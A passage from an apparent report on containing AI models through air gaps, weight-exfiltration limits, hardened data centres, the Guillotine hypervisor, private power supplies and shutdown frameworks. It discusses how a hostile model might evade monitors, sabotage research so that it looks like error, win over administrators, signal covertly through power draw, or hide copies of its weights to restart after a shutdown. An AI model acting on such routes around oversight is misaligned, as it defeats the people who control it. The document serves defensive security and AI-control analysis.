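The times also depend on how much of the link the thief can use. A thief who hid the data in a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long. If a company kept the same model in ten enclaves, a thief who controlled all ten links could send a different part of the weights through each and finish in a tenth of the time. The company therefore needs to consider the combined limit across all enclaves as well as the limit on each. The stolen data would still only have reached the wider network, and someone would have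 to carry it across the outer air gap.

The method is practical because text takes up so little data. A link of 10 kilobits per second carries 1,250 bytes per second, or about 300 tokens (word fragments) at four bytes each. By RAND's rule of thumb that three words make about four tokens, this is about 230 words per second, enough for almost 60 people reading continuously at four words per second each. AI agents would use up the capacity much faster. Six agents writing 50 tokens per second each would fill the link, and a company automating its research would want to run many more.

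Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the traffic. The enclave could send only the model's answer, without its intermediate reasoning, or it could house the systems that exchange the most data with the model. The model could also send short plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes furthest, with a design in which the most capable model only answers questions, within a strict limit on bits. A weaker model outside asks the questions and writes the full text. This resembles the yes-or-no answers that Babcock and colleagues proposed for a superintelligent system, except that a machine asks the questions.

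The draft does not set a figure for the limit, so each company would have to work one out from the size of its model and its own threat model. RAND's experts debated the idea heatedly. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that need not hinder legitimate work, while others considered it ineffective and very harmful to such work. Much of that disagreement may be about how much output a model needs to produce. A limit that a small team asking questions would never notice could bring a large group of agents to a halt, and a video model would need a far faster link than a text model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, and suggests adding limits between machines inside the facility.

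No limit on data speed could keep a harmful plan in while still allowing useful answers. A plan of 10 kilobytes, roughly 1,900 words, is 80,000 bits long and would leave in eight seconds over the slowest link in the table. The method does not protect research secrets either, since a model's architecture is far smaller than its weights and an engineer can memorize it. RAND later drew up a separate set of five security levels for such secrets, with 44 possible routes of attack.

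### A data centre that only runs finished models

The SL5 draft has to allow for researchers, who need to change code and try things out. A facility that only runs finished models can be much simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such facilities, intended to meet level 5. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

The design relies on partitioning, one-way links and formal verification. Partitioning divides the facility into compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the next. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification, and RAND wants it for the protocols that pass data between compartments. Such proofs take a great deal of work even for small programs, which is one reason to limit the facility to the few features it needs.

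These techniques are well suited to preventing theft and tampering. They do less to prevent harmful answers, because a verified component will pass on a harmful answer if its specification allows text of that form.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes how designers can arrive at a facility with very similar constraints. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young used an engineering method that starts from the losses an owner wants to avoid instead of a list of known attacks. They listed every step a data centre performs, removed the steps and features it could do without, and defined what each remaining part must and must not do. The resulting service runs intermittently and tolerates delay. It uses custom machines with fixed software and no networking, and the site has few physical deliveries and hardly any staff.

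Each of these choices removes a route into the facility. If the software never changes, nobody can hide malicious code in an update, and if hardly anyone works there, a spy or a persuasive model has few people to influence. But with fixed software, a flaw discovered after construction may remain until someone rebuilds part of the system. Comer and Young still think this approach is more promising than adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, which they say has "limited upside".

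RAND now says that organisations can implement isolated AI facilities with proven technology, although its 2024 report considered level 5 out of reach. The 2024 report dealt with companies that needed to keep their models highly available online, and the 2026 design drops most of the requirements that made this hard to secure. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

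### Guillotine and the hostile model

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) addresses the opposite danger, an attack by the trained model itself. It assumes that the model may study the machine it runs on in order to escape. The paper proposes a new kind of hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, along with chips designed for it.

An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises, so traces of its activity can leak to them through side channels. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and memory. No wire leads from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model cannot read it even if the software has a flaw. But the hypervisor can pause the model, inspect and change its memory, run it one step at a time, or cut its power. It can also stop the model from creating new executable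 code, which Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to self-improvement.

The model can reach other devices, even the graphics processors, only by leaving a request in a shared area of memory. The hypervisor checks whether the request is reasonable and, if so, operates the device for the model. It can log all this traffic and pass it to a misbehaviour detector. When the hypervisor connects to another computer, it presents a certificate that warns of a potentially dangerous AI model. It refuses to connect to other Guillotine systems so that models cannot work together to improve themselves.

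If the detector raises an alarm, the system can move through increasingly severe levels of isolation:

- In **standard** operation, the model uses its permitted connections under supervision.
- On **probation**, it has fewer connections, or the hypervisor logs more of what it does.
- When **severed**, it has no connections, but its machines stay on so that staff can study it.
- When **offline**, all processors lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables.
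- **Decapitation** damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
- **Immolation** destroys the facility's equipment, for instance by fire or flooding.

Guillotine starts with logical isolation and switches to physical isolation when something goes wrong. The model can therefore be useful online, but it may do harm before anyone reacts.

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can make it stricter, but it takes five to relax it. A model would have to win over five of them either to loosen its restrictions or to stop the others from tightening them. The control console and the hypervisor also exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline. However, a simple fault or an attacker who blocks the signals can also shut down the service.

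The detector is the weakest part of the proposal. Mickens and colleagues list several methods it might use but do not otherwise specify how it would work, even though they count it among the components that everyone must trust. If a model sabotaged research in a way that looked like ordinary error, the detector might never raise an alarm, and the physical switches would then be useless.

Guillotine also conflicts with the SL5 draft over access to the model's internals. The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that hide the weights from the surrounding computer, in case a thief controls it. Guillotine calls for a supervisor that can examine each step of the model's computation, in case the model is hostile. A facility that did both would need to give the supervisor special access, which would make the supervisor an attractive target for thieves.

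### What exists so far

Some components are already available. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic limits outgoing data to protect its weights. Anthropic has also described confidential inference as part of its plans for weight security. With this method, only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can decrypt the data. Mickens and colleagues cite two earlier projects, seL4 and mC2, that proved hypervisors free of whole classes of error.

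The complete facilities are still proposals. RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping of its inference data centres, and Mickens and colleagues present an architecture without reporting that they have built it. According to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is prototyping mock data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. But Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether chips that meet their requirements will be available in time.

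Official standards are at an early stage too. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 draft and another on a RAND standard for level 3 at a workshop on AI data centre security. In July 2026 it released the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses threats and gaps and makes some basic recommendations. The legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) connects this draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

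## What does a separate power supply add?

Complete facilities for isolating AI from networks are still proposals, but many AI sites already generate their own electricity. A separate power supply can stop electrical faults from spreading between a site and the public grid, and it can remove a power line that outsiders could eavesdrop on. But it also works against containment, because no utility can stop the site by cutting off its electricity.

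### Why developers build their own power plants

A power plant is "behind the meter" when it sits on the customer's side of the utility's meter and feeds the customer directly. A site with such a plant may still buy electricity from the grid. The law firm Troutman (2026) uses "off-grid" only for projects that have no grid connection and generate all their own power. News reports often mix the two terms, so published off-grid totals can include sites that have a grid connection or expect to get one.

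The market research firm Cleanview tracks off-grid gas plants for data centers in the United States. According to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), developers had announced more than 100 of these plants by October 2026, with a combined capacity of over 115 gigawatts (GW). That is more than double California's peak demand. Only 4.9 GW was running and another 15.8 GW was under construction, so construction had not started on about four-fifths of the total. Still, the running capacity had passed the 3 GW that Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* had forecast for the end of 2026.

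The plans are growing quickly too. In *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, Thomas (2026), who runs Cleanview, put the announced total in June at about 90 GW. This was spread over 59 data centres and made up more than a quarter of all planned US data-centre capacity. The energy research firm BloombergNEF counted about 114 GW planned worldwide in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November, it counted 181 GW in the US, the UK and mainland Europe, according to the Czech news site Refresher's *Hrozba pro klima*. The two firms cover different regions, so their totals are not directly comparable.

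Developers build these private plants mainly to save time. Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF calls speed the biggest motivator, according to Newsroom America. A private plant generally costs more than a grid connection, but approval for a connection can take as long as a decade. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) estimates that a site can start running off-grid in about 24 months, roughly the time it takes to get small gas turbines, compared with 48 to 60 months for a grid connection. *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), an AFP article published by New Vision, also says that companies are doing this "to get online faster".

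Individual projects follow the same pattern. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on its own eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the local utility could not connect it for many years. Cleanview reports that Vantage plans to join the grid eventually. The AI infrastructure company Crusoe built a 300-megawatt (MW) gas plant in Abilene, Texas. Its data centre chief, quoted in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026), said the plant supplements a limited utility supply while the company waits for more. Google, historically reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, according to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis (2026).

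A developer that builds a power plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection has no particular reason to cut the site's network cables. It may also connect to the grid as soon as the utility is ready. The boom in private power is therefore weak evidence of how many AI systems run in isolation.

### Surviving a blackout, and disturbing the grid

An off-grid site can keep running when the public grid fails, but it depends wholly on its own power plant. Ghosh and colleagues simulated a 300 MW site with eight 40 MW turbines, just enough to supply it. If one turbine failed, the other seven could provide at most 280 MW, so the owner would have to buy spare turbines or accept outages.

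Ordinary grid-connected data centres also have some power of their own. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes how it works. When the grid voltage dips, batteries take over immediately. If the grid does not recover, they keep the computers running until a backup generator starts. Some sites use a flywheel instead of batteries.

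This equipment protects the computers but can disturb other users of the grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* places the failure in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Equipment at both ends of the line tried three times to restore it automatically, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection cleared them all correctly. But the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the faults, and about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid. NERC found that all the lost demand came from data centres and that their own equipment had disconnected them.

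Most of the loss came from a control that counts voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, it typically moves a site to backup power and keeps it there until staff reconnect it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

When demand drops suddenly, generators briefly produce too much power, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz, compared with a normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. NERC did not consider this dangerous, but it worried about the precedent because grid operators have always planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, not for losses of demand on this scale.

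Larger losses have followed. The regional grid operator PJM reports another sudden transfer of about 1,500 MW in the same utility's area in February 2025, although Energy Connects gives the figure as 1.8 GW. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a line out of service in northern Virginia, and about 3,800 MW of data-centre load left the grid, almost 4% of all demand on PJM's system. The loss of the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect. PJM brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, but one of its managers complained that the sites should have stayed connected through such a routine fault.

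Six days before that event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write enforceable reliability standards for such customers. NERC must submit the first set by the end of 2026. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through brief faults to follow in 2027.

An entirely off-grid site can't cause these shocks to the public grid because it isn't connected to it. A site with both a grid connection and its own plant can still disconnect without warning, and a plant built for continuous use would let it stay disconnected for longer than emergency generators would.

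### How AI training makes power demand swing

Even a data centre that stays connected can cause problems for the grid. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, then start again. *EasyRider*, a proposal for steadier power supplies, gives the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, whose power draw falls by 80% almost instantly when it pauses. Across a whole data centre, *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the swings at up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Some grid operators limit how quickly a large customer may change its demand. Ghosh and colleagues list limits of 10 MW per minute in Alberta, Canada, and 60 MW per minute in Denmark.

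One remedy is to run meaningless calculations on the chips during pauses in training, so that the power draw does not collapse. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that Meta uses to do this on a cluster of 83,000 chips. The program scales back when it interferes with the real work. It can draw up to 800 watts per chip, or about 66 MW if every chip ran it at once. Training slowed by less than 3%, and the swings that training had caused disappeared from the cluster's power curve.

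Hardware can achieve a similar effect without the wasted calculations. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes fitting each rack of computers with a power supply that spreads a sudden change over thirty seconds or more. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of power systems for AI data centres, describes software smoothing as useful only as a supplement to other measures. One likely reason is that the smoothing program runs on the same machines as the training job. If those machines crash or lose power, the program stops too, just when a gradual change is most important for the grid.

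### Why a small grid has less room for error

Swings that a public grid can absorb may be too large for a private one. In a conventional power station, a heavy rotor spins in step with the grid's frequency. When demand jumps, the extra energy comes at first from the rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls until the engines receive more fuel. Inertia is this resistance to a change in speed. Immediately after a jump in demand, the frequency falls at a rate of

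f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the jump in demand and S is the combined rating of the generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply that full rating.

Suppose demand jumps by 100 MW and the inertia constant, H, is four seconds. On a public grid with 100,000 MW of generators, the frequency would start to fall by 0.0075 Hz per second, which is negligible. On a private grid with 400 MW, it would start to fall by almost 1.9 Hz per second. If nothing corrected it, the frequency would drop by 0.6 Hz in about a third of a second.

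*Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to work out how large a jump in demand a small grid can take. The simulated diesel system was rated at 2.5 megavolt-amperes (roughly 2.5 MW), and its frequency had to stay within 0.6 Hz of normal. Depending on the generator's settings, the largest single jump it could tolerate was 192 to 381 kilowatts, about 8% to 15% of its rating. Doubling the inertia from the lowest value tested raised one limit from 192 to 250 kilowatts, and retuning the control that feeds the engine raised another from 276 to 332 kilowatts.

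AI training is harder on the generator than a single jump in power demand, because work pauses and then resumes. If the second change comes while the generator is still reacting to the first, their effects can add up. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced the largest safe size for each change to 69–75% of the single-jump limit. Changes about two seconds apart no longer interfered much with each other.

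They suggest that a data centre could schedule its computing to stay within such limits. Their method checked an hour of planned demand in about 1.2 seconds, while a full simulation took 136 seconds, and it never classed demand as safe when the full simulation showed it to be unsafe. However, they tested it only on artificial demand patterns and simulated generators. At an isolated site, staff would have to enter the limits by hand, because a live data link from the power plant would break the air gap.

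At the scale of a large AI site, batteries can do much of what inertia does on a public grid. In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, demand swung between 200 and 300 MW. With gas turbines alone, the frequency rose as high as 61.5 Hz, and the repeated strain would have shortened the turbines' lives. Adding two spare turbines helped, but not enough for Ghosh and colleagues to recommend the design. A combination of four turbines and a large battery system with grid-forming inverters solved the problem. These inverters are electronics that set the frequency themselves instead of following the generators. Batteries with ordinary inverters did not work, because they followed the turbines' unsteady frequency.

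### What the supply line can reveal

A computer's power draw changes with its work, so someone who can measure its supply line may learn something about that work. The SL5 draft therefore requires power conditioning in every red zone. Conditioning equipment generally sits between the computers and the outside line and keeps the line from carrying a usable trace of the work. Thiergart and colleagues specify dedicated equipment, so a red zone may not rely on a supply it shares with the rest of the building. The requirement follows TEMPEST, a set of US government standards against leaks through stray signals.

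A site can meet this requirement on the public grid. If it generates its own electricity, outsiders have no utility line to measure, but the site still needs power conditioning because the private plant's meters and controls may record the same changes in demand. A supplier that monitors the plant remotely may receive those records.

Smoothing demand to help the generators could also hide some of this information, because it removes rapid changes. But the methods from Meta and *EasyRider* were designed to keep the electricity stable, not to hide information. A change spread over thirty seconds would still show roughly when a long training run began and ended.

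Smoothing software offers even less protection against a model that sends messages through its power draw, the scenario Babcock and colleagues imagined. Meta's program runs on the same chips as the training job and reduces its own use of them when that job needs them, so a site should not rely on it against a model that controls some of the work. Conditioning hardware is safer because it works whether or not the software on the chips behaves as intended.

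### Why cutting the utility feed does not stop the computers

Backup equipment that keeps a site running through a blackout also keeps it running when someone cuts the power to stop it. Suppose a model at a 100 MW site becomes dangerous and the utility cuts the feed. The site's batteries take over at once. To run the site for five minutes, they must hold 100 MW × 5/60 hours, or about 8.3 MWh. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a standard battery container now holds more than 6 MWh, so two containers store enough energy. At the prices they quote, 8.3 MWh of batteries would cost between about $330,000 and $500,000.

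Five minutes of battery power is long enough to start a gas engine, even from cold. A gas turbine needs about ten minutes, which would double the battery requirement. Once either is running, the site can operate for as long as it has fuel.

Ghosh and colleagues simulated the sudden loss of the grid at a 300 MW site. The batteries took over, two turbines joined a second later, and the voltage on the site's main supply never fell by more than about 3%. In a real case in July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia stayed off the public grid for hours but ran on backup power, so disconnection did not shut them down.

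To stop such a site, someone has to shut down the generators and disconnect the batteries from the computers. Power systems in data centres are usually designed to keep the computers running. At Meta's cluster, for example, a program lowers the chips' power when a circuit nears its limit, so that they can keep working. If a machine loses contact with this program, it falls back to a safe power level and keeps working. Guillotine, by contrast, goes offline when its control signals stop. A site therefore needs a separate emergency stop that cuts power if the stop itself fails. The site cannot safely rely on software alone, since an automatic stop failed during the OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026.

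### Who can order a self-powered site to stop?

The site's operator can cut the power fastest because its staff can reach the switches. But they may not do so if the operator disagrees that there is an emergency or if the model has misled them. If another company owns the power plant, that company could also shut it down. A gas supplier could stop the turbines by closing a valve, but this would not stop a generator with its own diesel tank, or solar panels with batteries, which need no fuel.

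A government can act through permits and courts, but this may be far too slow. xAI's campus in Memphis has used dozens of gas turbines since 2024, some of them without permits. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the legal disputes over them were still going on. An inspector with emergency powers could act faster, but would still need physical access to the site or help from its staff.

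Rules for the grid can miss self-powered sites, as in Texas, the state with the most planned on-site gas capacity in BloombergNEF's March count. Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) deals with large electricity customers, generally those that need at least 75 MW. New ones must have equipment that lets their utility cut their demand when a power shortage forces the grid operator to order blackouts. In an emergency, the operator can also require customers with substantial backup generation to reduce their demand or run their own generators.

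These powers exist to protect the electricity supply. A data centre that switches to its generators relieves the grid even if all its computers keep running, and a site with no grid connection has no grid demand to cut. The law therefore lets Texas take AI sites off the grid but doesn't give it a reliable way to stop the AI.

In August 2026, Texas paused approvals of data centres, except for those that power themselves. The exemption makes sense if the concern is strain on the grid, but it also gives developers another reason to build sites that a utility cannot switch off. Neither the pause nor the exemption was designed to contain an AI system, so a state that wanted an emergency stop would need a rule that applied to the computers regardless of their power source.

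### Containing an AI by shutting down what it depends on

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what governments could do if an AI system were already operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. Containment means shutting down or restricting enough of these to stop the system from acting freely.

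Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, much as trading programs can crash a market. The remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic interruption that people can reset once they fix the cause. In an adversarial incident, a system works against the people trying to control it, so authorities take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

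The framework sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. A private power supply makes the measures in each class harder to carry out.

| Class | What authorities shut down | Difficulty at a self-powered site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Someone must stop the plant and batteries on site |
| 1 | Groups of data centres or parts of the network | Authorities must reach each site, though cutting its network still works |
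| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power | The site may keep running after the public has lost electricity |

Class 2 would itself be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher expects it to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control over the future. Private power plants make this option even worse. Shutting down the public grid would black out homes and hospitals first, while an AI site with its own plant would keep running until somebody stopped that plant too. Governments would have to include private plants in their plans from the start.

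The framework proposes that all large-scale power generation have a physical shutdown that people control and that no computer attack can bypass. Two people would have to prove their identity in person to restart a plant. Applying this rule to the private plants that serve AI sites would restore much of the control that a utility has over an ordinary customer. The rule would also have to cover the sites' batteries, which can run a site for a while after its generators stop.

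The framework is a conceptual outline, and Gruetzemacher says a practical version would take significant further work. It leaves out how authorities would detect an incident and confirm that it was real, a serious omission because a false alarm could shut down a country's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that containment depends on authorities being able to reach the infrastructure a system uses. A capable adversary might have spread to consumer devices, which a shutdown order for data centres would not cover.

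Copies of this kind are the main limit on any off switch, because cutting power stops only the machines that lose it and a model with copies elsewhere keeps running. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides its weights across many consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news for signs that the emergency is over and then restarts the system. Lifting containment before finding such copies could put everyone back where they were before the shutdown. One extreme remedy is to restore electricity but leave networks disconnected until people have replaced the affected equipment.

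An off switch is therefore most useful at a site that is also physically isolated. If the air gap has held and nobody has carried the weights out, every running copy of the model is inside the site, and shutting off the generators and batteries stops them all. But the weights remain on the site's storage devices, so the model can run again once someone restores the power.

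## How do data, updates and attacks cross an air gap?

An isolated AI site needs regular deliveries of training data and patches, which are software updates that fix flaws. Chips and disks fail, so staff bring in replacements, and some repairs need a technician from the manufacturer. The results also have to leave the site to be useful.

Factories and power stations have the same problem. Voster (2026), in *The Thin Air Gap*, notes that operators often update industrial machinery with USB devices, although these pose a serious security risk. A site can reduce deliveries across the gap by never changing its software, as RAND proposes for its inference data centres, but then it can't patch flaws.

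Replacement parts need inspection before installation. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware. For AI chips, they want companies to test a sample of each purchase, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code. Sampling will usually catch a fault that affects a whole batch, but it will probably miss a single altered chip. If one chip in a delivery of 10,000 is altered and staff test 100, they have a 1% chance of picking it.

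The same draft requires staff to escort a visiting technician at all times and log everything the technician does. This helps only if the escort understands the work well enough to notice when something is wrong.

### One software update, from download to installation

The SL5 draft's separate requirements for updates can be combined into a single procedure, though the draft doesn't set one out itself. Suppose the maker of a site's AI chips releases a patch for the software that controls them, and the company wants to install it in a weight enclave.

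**Receipt.** An isolated computer can't check for updates, so someone has to find out that a patch exists. An employee then downloads it on an internet-connected machine and verifies the maker's digital signature. A malicious patch may still have a genuine signature if attackers have broken into the maker's systems.

**Staging.** The patch waits in the physically separate staging area until it passes screening. The main danger at this step is that someone in a hurry will run a cable from there into the protected network. The site would then have no air gap, and perhaps nobody else would know.

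**Scanning.** Automated scanners search the patch for malicious code. They recognise known attacks much better than new ones, and they need regular updates, which have to cross the air gap by the same route. Some companies may also use an AI model to review code, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could write code specifically to mislead it.

**Human review.** If a scanner flags a patch, fails to process it or gives an ambiguous result, the patch goes into quarantine for a person to examine. The company may review everything in quarantine or only a sample large enough to check that the scanners work. Software for a weight enclave also has to pass testing, even if no scanner flags it. But a patch may change thousands of lines of code, and a hidden fault may appear only under conditions the tests don't cover.

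The company then adds its own signature to show that it has approved the patch. Anyone who steals the signing key can approve anything, so it makes sense to require two people to use it. Firmware is an exception because, under the draft, AI chips would accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This prevents an intruder who controls the rest of the computer from replacing the firmware, but the site depends on the manufacturer to guard its key.

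A member of staff copies a patch to a drive and carries it across the air gap. Malicious code on the computer that writes the drive can add its own files. It may also use the drive to take data out if the drive later returns to a connected machine. A site can prevent data from leaving this way by keeping every drive that comes in, though it still needs some way to export results.

**Installation.** The machine checks the signature and installs the patch. Even a patch with no malicious code may break other software or disable a protection, so staff need to repeat their security tests. They also need to keep the previous version, because the maker can't log in remotely to repair a failed installation.

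The flaw stays open until this process is finished, so a company has to balance the risk of a bad patch against the risk of a late one. It can usually wait longer to patch an isolated machine, because fewer attackers can reach the flaw.

### How a one-way link works

Carrying drives is impractical for data that flows constantly, such as equipment readings, but a one-way link can move it. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and a light detector at the receiving end, whereas ordinary fibre equipment has both at each end. The receiving end has no light source connected to the fibre, so software there cannot send anything back unless an attacker changes the hardware.

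A one-way link prevents the receiver from confirming that data has arrived. In most internet transfers, the receiver acknowledges what it gets, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged and slows down if the receiver falls behind. A strictly one-way link cannot allow acknowledgements, because they are data travelling in the closed direction, and a malicious program could hide a message in their timing.

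Operators work around this by placing a computer on each side of the link. The sending computer accepts data from the local network, acknowledges it there, and transmits it across the link at a pace the receiver should be able to handle. It also sends extra copies or error-correcting data. The data travels in small numbered blocks called packets, so the receiver can detect a missing one, but it can't request it again.

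Suppose the link loses one packet in a thousand at random and a file contains a million packets. If the computer sends each packet once, about 1,000 will be missing. If it sends each one three times, the chance of losing all three copies of a given packet is one in a billion, so only about one file in a thousand will be incomplete. In practice, losses often come in bursts, so the copies should be spaced out.

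The hardware controls only the direction of the data, not its contents. An outbound link from an AI site therefore needs a speed limit like the one on a weight enclave, and data arriving over an inbound link still needs screening. A service that receives questions and returns answers needs a link in each direction, which together form a two-way connection that an attacker could use to send commands and collect the results.

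### AI that watches a power plant

Power plants already use one-way transfer, and it suits AI that monitors machinery. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published guidance on adding AI to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) encourages operators to push data out of the control network for the AI to use, so that the AI has no lasting access to the network. Where data has to reach business networks, the guidance also recommends one-way transfers and staging areas that keep an audit record.

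CISA illustrates this with predictive maintenance. In one fictional example, an operator wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails and hopes to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The plant exports sensor readings, and an AI with read-only access recommends when to service the equipment. Engineers then review the recommendation through the plant's usual process for approving changes. If the AI is wrong, they may replace a part too early or miss a failure, but the AI can't operate the generator.

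The AI can affect the machinery only through the engineers, so the arrangement depends on their judgement. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it, and that false alarms will distract them. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against separate sensors or their own senses. If an engineer approves every recommendation out of habit, the AI has almost as much control as it would with a direct connection to the machinery.

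CISA does not rule out letting AI control equipment directly, but it advises operators to limit active control without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also advises them to keep a fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation. It says large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

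The advice also falls short of requiring physical isolation. Software can push data out over an ordinary two-way connection, but this isolates the system only logically. Some controllers run their own small AI models, and updates to these models have to cross the barrier inwards. Other industrial devices have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so CISA tells operators to ask suppliers whether their products can work without one. An operator that doesn't ask might connect an isolated plant to the internet by replacing a device.

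Exporting the readings is itself a risk, because voltage, temperature and pressure can reveal what a plant is doing. A model trained on these readings may retain the information long after the plant would have discarded it. CISA considers network diagrams and other engineering records especially valuable to attackers because they stay useful for years.

### A forgotten line at a nuclear plant

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It produced so much network traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate with one another. The system that displays the reactor's main safety readings was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant process computer was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

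In a 2003 notice, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traced the infection to a consultant's data line. The plant's network was connected to the owner's corporate network, so it wasn't air-gapped. A firewall between the corporate network and the outside world would have blocked the worm, but the consultant's line bypassed it.

The owner had missed two chances to prevent this. In February 2002, the NRC had warned plant owners about such connections, but the company's IT staff handled the warning without telling the plant's computer engineers. In July 2002, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw, but the engineers didn't know about it.

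Operators used the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, according to CBS News. Neither system controlled the reactor, and the worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. The plant had been shut down since February 2002 for an unrelated fault. OODA Loop (2003) quotes an NRC statement that safety-related systems must either be isolated or have only outgoing communication.

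In a letter to the NRC, Congressman Edward Markey (2003) suggested that the safety display existed because monitoring equipment had failed during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He also asked what would have happened if the reactor had been running. The company's remedies were a firewall between the plant and corporate networks, a process for reviewing new patches, and a requirement that staff document every external connection.

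### Attacks that people carried in

Agent.btz and Stuxnet both crossed air gaps. In 2008, the Agent.btz worm spread from an infected flash drive into US military networks, including classified ones, and the Pentagon temporarily banned such drives. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Its code contained the sabotage instructions, so it didn't need live commands from outside.

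The Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying* reports that investigators found evidence that someone had physically planted Stuxnet at the site. The person who carried it in may not have known they had it. A 2021 review of malware for air-gapped networks by the security company ESET links Stuxnet to a Windows flaw that let malicious code on a USB drive run without any action by the user.

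ESET compared all 17 publicly known air-gap malware frameworks, which are sets of programs designed to work together across an air gap. All of them used USB drives to carry data, attacked Windows computers and spied in some way. At least one was also capable of sabotage. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or files that start automatically.

Attackers could operate most of these frameworks remotely. They first infected a connected computer, sometimes by email, which then infected USB drives that staff carried to the isolated network. In rarer cases, the attackers seem to have needed a person on site. About half of the frameworks could only send stolen data out. The rest could also receive commands on a drive, although most supported only a few simple ones. An air gap therefore doesn't completely prevent remote control, but the attacker has to wait for someone to carry each command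 in and each result out.

The true number of frameworks is probably higher. Security companies find much of the malware they identify through reports that their software sends from customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send such reports. Several of the frameworks had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

Attacks have continued since the review. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying campaign against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's term for a well-resourced hacking group. GoldenJackal used some infected computers to collect files that were probably confidential, others to pass on commands, and others to send the files out. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped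 systems in Europe* adds that the group had attacked air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019.

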